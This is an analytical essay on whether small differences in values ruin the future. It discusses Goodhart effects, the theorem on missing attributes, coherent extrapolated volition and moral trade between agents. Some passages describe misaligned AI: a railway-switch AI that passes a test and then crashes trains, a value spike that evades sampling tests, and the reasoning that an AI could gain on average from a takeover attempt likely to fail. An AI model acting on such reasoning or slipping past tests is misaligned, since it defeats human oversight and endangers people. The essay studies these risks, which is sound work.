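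Readers of the forum version raised several objections in January 2026. David Mathers asked why we should be any better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. His objection has some force, because whether a society counts as a viatopia depends on where it will end up. Two societies could both be rich, peaceful and fond of debate, yet only one be a viatopia, because debate will lead the other to a terrible mistake. On the essay's own account, good futures are hard to recognise, so it should be hard to tell the two societies apart. Still, we can often see that something will help before we know where we are going. Avoiding a nuclear war, for example, would help almost anyone's plans.

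Wei Dai doubts that better arguments would win, since people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI may make this worse. In his view, solving the problem would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. If he's right, we have to solve this problem, which is one of the hardest, before we can reach a viatopia.

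Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't discuss concentrated power. MacAskill discussed it the following month in an interview with Rob Wiblin, saying he strongly favoured spreading power widely. Some people who worry about extinction want one powerful actor to guide humanity through the danger, but MacAskill thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection, and would be less likely to reflect at all without equals to argue with. He also pointed out that the people who rise to absolute power aren't a random sample, citing Stalin, Hitler and Mao.

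A reader called Simon asked when a viatopian and a protopian would act differently, since both want peace, wealth and safety. They should differ when those goods conflict with keeping options open. For example, a protopian would be more tempted than a viatopian to let a government hand all major decisions to one untested AI system if that could end poverty ten years sooner. But the items on MacAskill's own list can conflict too. He wants a wide range of futures to remain possible, but also wants institutions so stable that nobody can easily overturn them. A constitution strong enough to stop a would-be dictator may also stop later generations from correcting a mistake in it.

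## Does a small difference in values make a large difference to the future?

Suppose Anna and Ben agree about nearly everything that matters, and Ben decides what happens to every galaxy within reach. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 to Anna and her own ideal future is worth 1, Ben's ideal future might be worth 0.95 to her, or 0.001. Yudkowsky's examples of minds without boredom or consciousness show that a loss as large as 0.999 is conceivable, but not how quickly the value of the future usually falls as two sets of values move apart.

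The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to make the question more exact by comparing two agents who would hold slightly different values after reflection. He defines value fragility as the claim that if one of them optimises the future very intensely, we should by default expect the result to be worth little to the other.

He separates this from the claim that people who start with slightly different desires and convictions would still differ after learning more and thinking longer. Either claim could be true without the other. Reflection might bring almost everyone to the same values, even if anyone whose values still differed slightly would ruin the future in everyone else's view. Or people might still have very different values after reflection, but find each other's ideal futures fairly good. Anna should expect to dislike her neighbour's ideal future only if both claims are true.

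Fragility also matters for agents that never reflect. An AI might keep making paperclips even though a little more thought would have led it to prefer staples, but that would not make its paperclips any better.

### How measures that agree come apart

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, the lines all follow the same route, so it doesn't matter which one you take. Beyond that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, because both have fitted their theories to the same familiar cases. Alexander suggests that, at the extremes, the utilitarian theory would have us fill the universe with rats on heroin, and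 the religious one would have us sing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state the most extreme version as the hypothesis that virtually any goal leads to human extinction if an agent pursues it far enough. They ask which formal models could test this hypothesis.

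An example with invented numbers shows how harder optimisation can make things worse. Suppose the true value of a possible future is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent scores each future at its true value, except that one in 10,000 also gets a mistaken bonus of anything from 0 to 1,000 points. If the agent picks the highest-scoring of ten futures, there is only a 0.1% chance that any of them has a mistaken bonus, and the one it picks is worth about 0.91 on average. If it picks from a million, about a hundred will have mistaken bonuses. The winner will almost always be the future with the biggest bonus, and its true value will be about 0.5 on average, little better than a random pick. In reality, most possible arrangements of matter are presumably worthless, so a random pick would be worthless too.

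Searching harder does damage when the mistakes vary much more than the true values do. Large mistakes alone aren't enough, because if every mistaken future got the same bonus of 2 points, the agent would still choose the best of the hundred, with a true value of about 0.99. Carlsmith says the general argument isn't airtight, and that its defenders need to explain when and why the two measures stop agreeing.

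### Two goods and a fixed budget

A simple way for two people's values to differ is for one person to leave out something the other cares about. Suppose there are 100 galaxies to divide between friendship and discovery, and Anna cares about both. If Ben cares only about friendship, he will give discovery nothing, however few galaxies it would need, because each one would leave one fewer for friendship. If he cares about both but underrates discovery, he might give it 10 galaxies. The table shows what his choices are worth to Anna, on a scale where her ideal division is worth 1. The numbers of galaxies for friendship and discovery are f and d.

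| How Anna values the two goods | Ben ignores discovery (100 and 0) | Ben underrates discovery (90 and 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Either will do: f + d | 1 | 1 |
| Each has diminishing returns: √f + √d | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Each multiplies the other: √(f × d) | 0 | 0.60 |
| She needs at least 5 galaxies of discovery, and then either will do | 0 | 1 |

If the goods add up with diminishing returns, Anna loses 29% of the value when Ben ignores discovery. She loses everything if the goods multiply or if she needs a minimum of each. Yudkowsky's examples persuade people whose values are like those in the bottom two rows. Someone with the values in the second row can agree that Ben left out something important and still think his future is quite good.

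The loss also depends on whether Ben's values have diminishing returns. Suppose he gives friendship a weight of 51 and discovery a weight of 49, with no diminishing returns for either. He will still give all 100 galaxies to friendship, because each one does slightly more good there by his standards. Anna then loses as much from this tiny error in the weights as she would if he didn't value discovery at all. If Ben had diminishing returns like hers, the same error would barely change how he divided the galaxies.

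### The theorem about missing attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result about goals that omit something a person cares about. Their model describes the state of the world as a list of attributes that matter to her, each with a lowest possible level. Raising any attribute increases her utility but uses more of a limited supply of resources. A robot pursues a goal that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. Utility, resource use and the robot's goal all change without sudden jumps as the attributes change.

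If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the robot ignores will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an ignored attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one it counts. This needn't be a disaster, as the top row of the table shows.

Their main theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. Pick any level of utility, however terrible. If the minimum of an ignored attribute is low enough, the robot's optimisation will eventually bring the person down to the chosen level or below. This is true for every such goal and every ignored attribute exactly when, for each level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, compactness here means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The condition is met if three things are true:

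- Utility and resource use are both sums of separate contributions from each attribute.
- The resource cost of raising an attribute by one unit never falls below some positive amount.
- The extra utility from spending more on an attribute keeps shrinking towards zero.

Diminishing returns limited Anna's loss, but they help to cause a disaster here because things can fall much further. Suppose each of two attributes contributes 1 − e^(−z) to a person's utility at level z, and both start at 0. A robot that cares only about one of them can raise it by a unit for each unit it takes from the other. If the ignored attribute can fall only to −1, her utility drops from 0 to about −1.1. If it can fall to −5, her utility drops to about −146, because the attribute that the robot raises can never add more than 1 to offset the loss.

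Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and the squares of these four can't add up to more than 100. If none can be negative, the best total is 20, with 5 of each. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement would raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the others to 0, for a total of 14.1. That is 29% below the best, and perhaps worse than where the designers started, but it isn't a catastrophe.

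The theorem therefore matters most for values that can fall far below zero. Forgetting to tell a powerful agent about music could at worst lead to a universe with no music, but forgetting to tell it about suffering could lead to an enormous amount of pain, which is much closer to the theorem's worst case.

The theorem also assumes that nobody corrects the robot. The same paper proves that a person gains if the robot leaves the attributes missing from its goal unchanged and the goal otherwise matches her utility. She can also gain by regularly giving the robot a new goal, provided the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast she reacts.

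*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* reports a 2026 criticism by the philosopher Neth that a flawed goal might include every attribute but be cruder than the person's own values. The paper finds that such a goal can still go badly wrong if it trades the attributes off at the wrong rates. The paper's informal summary, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, gives the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and whose goal includes both the number of meals and how much customers enjoy them. The AI might spend its whole budget on the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice enjoyment completely.

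The damage is limited, though, if the agent's goal rises with everything Anna cares about, because the agent then won't pass up a chance to improve one of those things without harming another. At worst, it will choose the division she likes least among those where no such improvement is possible. In the example with 100 galaxies, that leaves her with 0.71 if she has diminishing returns and 0 if the goods multiply.

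### Rare errors and small errors

Two sets of values can be close because they rarely disagree or because they never disagree by much, and the consequences are very different. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* gives an example of a rare disagreement, in which an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the setting worth 0 makes two trains collide. The AI agrees about the first three settings but values the collision at 1. It would pass a test that allowed one mistake in four, but it would then crash the trains because it values that setting most.

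The paper proves that if people regard no state of the world as perfect, a single misjudged state is enough to allow the worst outcome, however many states there are. If they regard some states as perfect, an AI would have to misjudge all of those and one more before the worst outcome was certain. In a world with 1,000 states, 50 of them perfect, it would have to misjudge 51. People who would be fully satisfied with many different futures are therefore safer than people who want one particular future, at least from this kind of error.

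The paper proves that, for a world that varies continuously, no test of how often the AI disagrees with people can rule out a catastrophe. An AI's value function can always be the human one with a very narrow spike added at the world people value least, and a few other adjustments. A test that samples possible worlds will almost never land on the spike, but a powerful optimiser will bring about the world where it lies.

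These results show that a disastrous set of values could pass the test, but they don't show that training would produce one. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* describes its own spikes as "not particularly natural". Assuming that simpler values are more likely doesn't settle their probability, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe the values, and the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as we like.

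A difference in values is much safer if it is small for every possible future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes an error that looks small in tested cases from one that stays within a limit for every available course of action. Suppose Ben's score for every possible future is within 0.05 of Anna's. At worst, he overrates his favourite by 0.05 and underrates hers by 0.05, so by her scores his favourite is at most 0.1 worse than her own. In general, an error of at most ε everywhere loses at most 2ε of value, however hard Ben optimises. The railway AI would fail this standard badly, since it misjudges the collision by a full point. Nobody knows how to check such a limit for every possible future, but the claim that value is fragile under any small difference is wrong for differences of this kind.

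### How much a machine would have to learn

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about human preferences an AI would need if its goal depended only on outcomes. They begin with a humanoid robot, which illustrates how competence makes a bad goal dangerous. A robot whose actions come from a random neural network will fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal with great skill may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

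They prove a lower limit on the information needed to do at least as well as some safe threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × K

Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. K grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The formula divides by p because an agent that knows of only one safe outcome may be unable to reach it, so it needs a long list of alternatives. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that the list might take up millions or billions of terabytes.

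The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If an arbitrary goal typically scores 0.001, the threshold is 0.5, and p is one in a billion, then K is about 4 and the limit is four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Language models learn from far more text than that, though only some of it is evidence about what people value.

The proof also assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about how good any other is. Human values don't fit this assumption, since someone who knows that Anna hated one war can guess that she would hate the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to an agent that can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, and argue that it would still need a great deal of information. How much information an agent would need depends on how well it can apply what it has learned to unfamiliar cases.

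### What learned faces can show

Katja Grace, who studies risks from AI, has asked how complex and fragile human values are supposed to be. She noticed that the usual examples of slightly wrong values leave one value out completely, which is a very specific kind of error. The examples also tend to assume that an AI takes over the world suddenly and keeps its initial values forever. If AI gains influence gradually, people can keep correcting its values, and the result depends on whether they do so faster than it gains influence.

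Grace also uses the example of human faces. A face is too complicated for anyone to define fully, but machine learning systems trained on enough pictures generate convincing faces, including essential features such as the nose. Perhaps a system could learn human values from examples in the same way, without leaving out something vital like boredom.

Her critics reply that a generator produces typical faces, while an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an object-recognition network, they often get noise and patterns that people can't recognise. Someone who asks an AI for a very good essay also wants one near the top of the scale. And people are excellent at recognising faces but poor at recognising good futures, so they could train a system on futures that look wonderful but are terrible.

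Both sides seem to be partly right. The faces are good evidence that a machine can learn a complicated human concept without a definition, which weakens the argument that values are too complex to write down. But they don't show what happens when an agent searches for whatever scores highest on such a concept. An AI might understand what makes a life good about as well as a thoughtful person does, and still give a few bad lives very high scores.

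Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, thinks much of this dispute comes from an incomplete question. Fragility measures sensitivity, so we have to say what changes and what stays fixed. Getting a number wrong in a maximiser's goal is different from changing the examples used to train a learning system. The same mistake can also do more damage in one kind of agent than in another.

A quantiliser, for example, picks at random from some top fraction of the options instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. Suppose it scores the same million futures as the agent that was misled by mistaken bonuses, and picks from the top 1%. About 100 of those 10,000 futures are mistakes, so it has a 99% chance of getting a future whose true value is at least about 0.99. An agent that always picks the highest score would almost certainly choose a mistake. Marklund and colleagues likewise prove that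 pursuing a flawed goal with limited force can make things better than they were.

### Must powerful agents optimise so hard?

Carlsmith doubts several assumptions about the agents in these arguments. He doesn't think the usual arguments justify much confidence that all sophisticated agents will maximise a single consistent utility function, which is how people often picture a superintelligence. An agent may also care about how it acts, not just what results. For instance, it might refuse to lie even when lying would bring about an outcome it prefers.

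The paperclip maximiser has other features that an AI needn't share. It wants more paperclips however many it has, and it cares equally about paperclips everywhere and at all times. An AI might get 99% of what it wants from one planet and need the other galaxies only for the last 1%. It might care only about the next few years, or it might want many things at once, as humans do. But variety alone wouldn't be enough, which Soares illustrates with a parable about endlessly varied puppet shows.

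These doubts make a worthless future less certain without making a good one likely. An AI that is satisfied with one planet leaves the rest for someone else, and the result depends on who that is. If an AI has many goals and only one of them needs vast resources, that goal may determine what happens to most of the galaxies.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith granted that slightly wrong long-term goals would lead to a roughly worthless world if an agent pursued them hard enough. But he argued that developers should aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and that this leaves more room for error. Image-recognition systems, for example, still make mistakes no person would make but are reliable enough to be useful. Carlsmith was about to join the AI company Anthropic, but wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

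He accepts that an AI with some long-term goals might find a way around its prohibitions, and that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations. But even if his plan works perfectly, it only postpones the decision about what to do with the galaxies. An obedient AI carries out someone's instructions, and that person's values may differ slightly from everyone else's.

### Whether humans are paperclip maximisers to one another

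In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why the argument that measures diverge at extremes wouldn't apply to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a life of perfect illusions, and Yudkowsky thinks either would ruin the future. If these friends still wanted such things after reflection, they would be much like paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

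Even people who seem to agree could want very different futures. Two hedonists might have slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, and each might think the other's hedonium nearly worthless. Classical and negative utilitarians often think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but given unlimited power, some classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while some negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Selfish people disagree more simply, because each wants good things for themselves.

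Carlsmith follows this idea to an absurd conclusion. If any difference in values ruins the future, Anna can trust only her present self with it, because other people's values differ from hers and a book, a love affair or indigestion might slightly change her own. Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith holds this view, and Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

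Believing that value is fragile could itself cause conflict. Suppose Ben values a future under Anna's control at 0.01 and a future under his own control at 1. If a failed attempt to seize control would leave him with nothing, he still gains on average from any attempt with more than a 1% chance of success. If he values her future at 0.9, the chance must be above 90%. The same calculation applies to an AI deciding whether to take over from humans. An AI that wants paperclips has as little reason to value a universe of human happiness as humans have to value a universe of paperclips, so it could gain on average even from an attempt that would probably fail.

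Some people hope that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. This would solve the problem, but nobody has shown that it would happen. People who hold this hope also have to explain why reflection would bring humans together but not bring AI systems together with us. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's tangle of competing drives to settle unpredictably as it reflects, but Carlsmith points out that human minds are tangled too. The explanation may be that humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringing, but someone would then have to show that these are similar enough to lead humans to agree.

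Others expect people's selfish wants to be satisfied eventually. A woman with a pleasant house, healthy children and a few million years to live may not want a galaxy for herself, so she might use it to fulfill her kinder and more impartial wishes. This could remove much of the conflict between Bob and Sally, but it would not help the two hedonists, because their impartial wishes conflict. If human wants can be satisfied, perhaps an AI's can too, in which case misaligned AI would also threaten the value of the future less.

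The most natural reply is that differences between humans are too small to matter. If people's scores for every possible future are within a small distance of one another, the 2ε limit keeps their losses small. Their scores may well be that close for ordinary futures, but the limit no longer holds if they disagree badly about even a few extreme futures, and an optimiser might choose one of those. People who make this reply also give up the claim that any small difference is ruinous. They need evidence about the size of particular differences, and they would need the same kind of evidence before concluding that a particular AI's values are fatal.

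We could also avoid the question by making sure that nobody controls everything. Humans have always had different values, and they have mostly relied on laws, bargains and checks on power. A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that if adding people with different values to the world were bad for us, we should regret that there are eight billion people rather than 800 million, and hardly anyone does. The comparison is reassuring about life among neighbours of roughly equal power, but less so about a universe divided between several agents with worthless goals. As Carlsmith says, agents with good values still need enough power to protect them.

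In a later essay, Carlsmith suggests an approach that doesn't require people to like one another's futures. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their money on paperclips and keep neat stacks of boxes in their back gardens. Most of us would find this odd but wouldn't think it gave us a right to take their houses. He distinguishes the fear that AI will kill and rob people from the fear that it will use distant resources in worthless ways. Ordinary morality has very firm rules against killing and theft, but under it people are much freer to waste what belongs to them, provided they aren't torturing anyone in private.

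Respect for property lets Anna treat Ben as a neighbour even if she thinks his plans are nearly worthless, and it gives her a reason not to seize his galaxies when she could. But if she has a linear view, she may have to accept the loss of almost everything she hoped for in half the universe. Respect for property also doesn't settle who should get a galaxy that nobody owns yet, which is currently every galaxy except, arguably, our own.

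## Would different agents come to agree, or trade their way to a good result?

Even if Anna and Ben want different futures, they could avoid ruining the future for each other by thinking for longer and coming to agree, or by striking a bargain while still disagreeing. If either happens reliably, it matters much less which values agents start with. MacAskill once estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would on average have less than 1% of the value it could have. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of the arguments about agreement and trade in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which he wrote with Moorhouse, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after a closer look.

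### What agreement would require

Agreement can produce a mostly-great future only if three things are true once people have reflected under good conditions. Most of those with power must hold the same moral view. That view must be right or, for an anti-realist, the one she would endorse on reflection. And the people who hold it must care enough about it to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of people who commented on their drafts thought even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what is best and doing it.

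Reflection about what is best will change what people do only if they want to do whatever is best, which is an unusual motive. Suppose Alice gives her money to fight poverty, and a convincing argument then shows her that something else would do more good. She might switch if she had wanted all along to do whatever is best, but she might carry on if she had wanted to help the poor.

People already agree about a good deal, and many policy disputes are about consequences rather than values. But much of the agreement is about things like health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, when the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the Church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Hardly anybody has reflected for long, either. With much more reflection, small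 differences between people could lead them to very different views, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

The history of moral change looks more encouraging. Over the last few centuries many societies have abolished slavery, given women more rights and adopted democracy, or at least claimed to. If reflection caused these changes, more reflection might continue them, but there are other explanations. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to win their conflicts, and might have lost ground if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. They may suit a modern economy that relies on human workers, in which case the trend could stop when machines do the work. Or countries may copy one another's values to avoid wars and make trade easier. We would also be inclined to approve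 of the changes whatever their direction, since we got our own values from them.

Much of this progress happened because the victims protested. The roughly 200 million chickens people kill each day can't protest, and designers could make digital minds that never complain. Not every moral view counts the last two centuries as progress, either. A total utilitarian might regret that American families shrank, because the United States would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four. So the history fits the idea that people are adapting to factories and trade as well as it fits the idea that they are slowly discovering moral truths.

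Superintelligent advisers could settle factual disputes and point out errors in reasoning, but people would still decide whether to listen. Politicians, for example, tend to pick advisers who share their outlook. People may also disregard what they expect they would conclude after more reflection. A man may suspect that after endless reflection he would see no reason to favour his wife over a stranger, but still buy her a birthday present.

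So far, little evidence supports the hope that people will become more generous once their selfish wants are satisfied. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wants also have no limit. Someone might want as many copies of themselves as possible, or more galaxies than a rival has.

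### A machine that works out what we would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a superintelligent machine that relies on reflection. Its programmers would have it predict what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that, rather than give it a list of moral principles. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and wants to help won't simply hand him box A, because in the sense that matters Fred wants box B.

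For harder questions, the machine would model what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish to be, and had grown up further alongside everyone else. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also wishes he were free of hatred, the machine wouldn't count the murder as something Fred really wants.

The machine would then look for wishes that people's improved selves strongly share. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes didn't converge, it would leave the choice open, and if they were too chaotic to predict, it would shut down harmlessly. Yudkowsky doubted some of these rules before he finished the essay, and he wanted humanity's improved wishes to be able to replace the whole scheme.

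He chose this design so that the programmers wouldn't decide for everyone. He imagines terrorists who can build such a machine and sincerely fear getting it wrong. He would urge them to consult what all of humanity would want after reflection instead of trusting their present convictions. They would give him the same advice, so he thinks he should take it.

But the result depends on whose minds the machine consults. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive at the time and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. He worried that only 20% of people might turn out to be kind after reflection, and that the other 80% might let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since this wouldn't harm the voters themselves. He still wouldn't rig the process to prevent this, because programmers who fix the answer in advance have in effect taken over the world. As a safeguard,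 he suggested a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or turn the machine off. But even a good outcome might horrify the judge, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800.

The result also depends on how the programmers define phrases such as "knew more". A woman who studied philosophy for fifty years and then worked on her character might end up with different values than if she had worked on her character first. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable definitions might lead to different results, each stable and each best by its own standards. He says he wouldn't mind, as long as the world was a nice place to live. This is hard to reconcile with *Value is Fragile*, which he wrote five years later. If small differences in values are as ruinous as he claims there, people who reached one of these results might think the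 others nearly worthless.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith discusses the theory that you should value whatever an ideal version of you would value. He is drawn to it but sees three problems. Somebody has to say what makes a version of you ideal, and it would be circular to leave that to the ideal version. Many equally good versions might disagree, which would leave what you should value indeterminate. And if you always wait to learn what your ideal self would choose, you may be passively avoiding a decision you have to make yourself.

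### Whether aliens and machines would agree with us

If there are moral facts, as realists believe, aliens, AI systems and humans might all discover the same ones, but they wouldn't necessarily act on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the true morality, if there is one, to strike most people as very strange. Some philosophers, called internalists, think nobody can believe an act is wrong without feeling some reluctance to do it. If they are right, people who suspect that living by the moral truth would mean giving up a lot may avoid learning it. Externalists think a person can hold such a belief and feel no reluctance, in which case a whole civilisation could know what is right and do something else.

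Agreement would be easier to reach under one version of realism. If pleasure is good in a way that anyone who feels it can detect, creatures with very different histories might come to value the same experiences just by having them. But this would work only for minds that can feel, and only for experiences they can have.

If there are no moral facts, nothing outside people's minds draws them towards the same view. Even two hedonists may disagree about which pleasure is best, and the possibilities include experiences no human has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare agreeing on one of them to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. Human nature seems to give too little guidance for people to settle on the same one.

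They therefore doubt the common view that humans would agree with one another after reflection but not with aliens or AI systems. If only a very narrow range of futures is good, something in the world would have to guide humans towards it for them to agree, and it would probably guide other minds too. Without such a guide, humans will disagree with one another as well as with other minds. This argument depends on the range being narrow. People who would be happy with many different futures might easily agree well enough with other humans and still share no values with a paperclip maximiser.

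Someone who expects no agreement might decide to seek as much power as she can. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against this with a calculation. Suppose she has a billionth of the world's power and multiplies it by a hundred. If nobody comes to share her values, the future gains about a millionth of the value it would have under her sole control. Suppose instead that broad agreement is possible, and that a surviving civilisation achieves 10% of the best feasible value. She would then add as much value by raising the chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand, and they think a lifetime's work could raise it by more than that.

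### Trading without agreeing

People who never agree can still make each other better off. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each thinks the world is better for the deal, though neither has changed their mind about morality. Even opponents can trade this way. If two people are about to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign, they can both give the money to Oxfam instead.

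A trade has to leave both people better off, by their own standards, than if they had acted separately. When no single arrangement does this, a lottery between arrangements might. Suppose two people could work together on one of their projects. Each values joint work on her own project at 10, joint work on the other's at 2, and working separately at 4. Neither will agree to work on the other's project, but if they toss a coin to choose the project, the expected value for each is 6, more than the 4 from working separately.

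Such deals need trust, because Victoria has to believe both that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord thinks the second kind of trust is a serious obstacle, since no contract can enforce a claim about what someone would otherwise have done. Someone might even start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop.

In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) asked roughly 4,300 Americans whether they would accept such deals, in two survey experiments before the 2024 presidential election. Large majorities were open to them, more so for party politics than for reproductive rights. People with stronger views were less willing, and the most common practical worry was whether the other side could be trusted. Respondents didn't have to act on their answers, so real support may be lower. The reluctance of people with strong views matters here because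 those who care most about distant galaxies will probably have unusually strong views about what to do with them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent assistants to be able to draw up contracts that nobody can break. Such contracts would prevent broken promises, but it would still be hard to know what people would have done without the deal.

### An exchange of galaxies

Suppose two groups each own half of every one of the twenty billion reachable galaxies. The hedonists want as much hedonium as possible and don't care where it is. The settlers want a rich, varied society in the Milky Way and don't mind what happens elsewhere as long as nothing suffers. If they don't trade, each group gets half of what it could have had. If the settlers trade their half of the distant galaxies for the hedonists' half of the Milky Way, they get everything they want, and the hedonists miss out on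 only one galaxy in twenty billion. The result resembles Pearce's compromise, but the groups reach it by bargaining.

If the settlers are replaced with expansionists, who want rich societies in every galaxy and think twice as many would be twice as good, exchanging galaxies no longer helps, because both groups value a distant galaxy as much as a near one. They can gain only if they find something to build that both like, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. In the table, a value of 1 means the whole universe goes to a group's favourite use.

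| Who is bargaining | Value to each without trade | Value to each with the best trade |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonists and settlers | 0.5 | about 1 |
| Hedonists and expansionists, if each finds the shared design 60% as good as its favourite | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hedonists and expansionists, if each finds the shared design 30% as good as its favourite | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When both groups have linear views, a shared design helps only if the values they put on it add up to more than 1. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that even a perfect design would only double what each group gets. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred groups to share a design that was nearly ideal by all their different standards.

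Groups that seem alike may have the least to offer each other. Two sects that want to fill the galaxies with temples to different gods can't share the temples, so either might do better trading with an environmentalist. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, someone suggests that people who want the future to stay recognisably human may be able to compromise with people who want radically different successors. That seems plausible if the first group mostly cares about what happens near the Earth, but much less so if they want humans in every galaxy.

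### Something that everyone wants a little

People with linear views can gain far more from trade if there are very many of them and they have one desire in common. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each. Every owner would most like to fill his galaxy with simulations of himself, which nobody else values. But each also values a galaxy of flourishing strangers a thousandth as much, whoever builds it. If each owner acts alone, he fills his galaxy with himself and gets 1 unit of value. If all of them build flourishing societies instead, each gets

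1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 units

The agreement pays only if there are more than a thousand owners. A dictator who owned every galaxy would fill them all with himself.

Voluntary contracts may not be enough to fund shared goods, because each owner would do best if everyone else kept the agreement and he broke it. An owner could even alter his own mind so that he no longer valued the shared good, and then refuse to contribute. Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely while letting a government tax people to pay for shared goods that they vote for.

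The benefit also depends on how people divide their resources. If they devote a fixed share to each kind of good, as people roughly do today, they won't increase the share for flourishing strangers just because each one takes less of their resources under an agreement. If the one thing everybody wanted a little were worthless, the agreement would still fill the universe with it.

### What could stop the bargaining

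Agents who can bargain can also threaten to create suffering unless others give up some of their galaxies. Whether or not the victims give in, they may well think the world is worse than if the agent threatening them had never existed. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carries out a threat.

If people carry out threats, a small amount of suffering could cancel a great deal of good. Suppose suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, and a galaxy can hold as much of one as of the other. If agents use 5% of the galaxies to carry out threats and the rest as well as possible, the future is worth 0.95 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.45, which isn't mostly-great. At 10%, it is worth −0.1, and extinction would have been better. A law against threats would help, but agents who expect to gain from threats might not accept one.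 Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied this problem closely and that little has been published about it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

Trade also can't help if the people with the right values own nothing. If a few people hold all the power, it's less likely that any of them has the right values. Power could also become this concentrated if one group seizes space early. In October 2026, Forethought published an article on whether a first mover could lock everyone else out. Even where power is widely spread, a majority might ban whatever a minority values most.

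The timing of the bargain also matters. If people divided up the galaxies now, most might choose a long and comfortable life on Earth and leave distant space to whoever cared about it. Once everyone is rich, more people will want galaxies, so those who hope to use them well will have more rivals. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic values, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. If everyone in that larger group were equally wealthy, the altruists might get only about 1% of distant space, and they would still have to agree among themselves about what to do with it.

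### A future divided among strangers

Carlsmith asks whether dividing the future among many agents is any better for someone than leaving it to one, if none of them shares her values. Many people feel that it is, but he finds it hard to say why. If a single ruler would fill the universe with paperclips, dividing it among several might only add staples and drawing pins, which are worth no more to her.

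He considers several possible reasons. With more agents, it is more likely that one of them has her values, but then her values have a share. Rivals might stop one another from pushing their goals to the extreme, where small differences in values do the most damage, though he can't think of a convincing example. Agents who have to deal with one another, as people in a city do, might also produce something good, but it isn't clear why it would be good by her standards. If the agents merged their goals into a single compromise, they might act like one ruler anyway. Kindness would more clearly help her, because if some of the agents care how things go by other people's standards, she can benefit without having any power.

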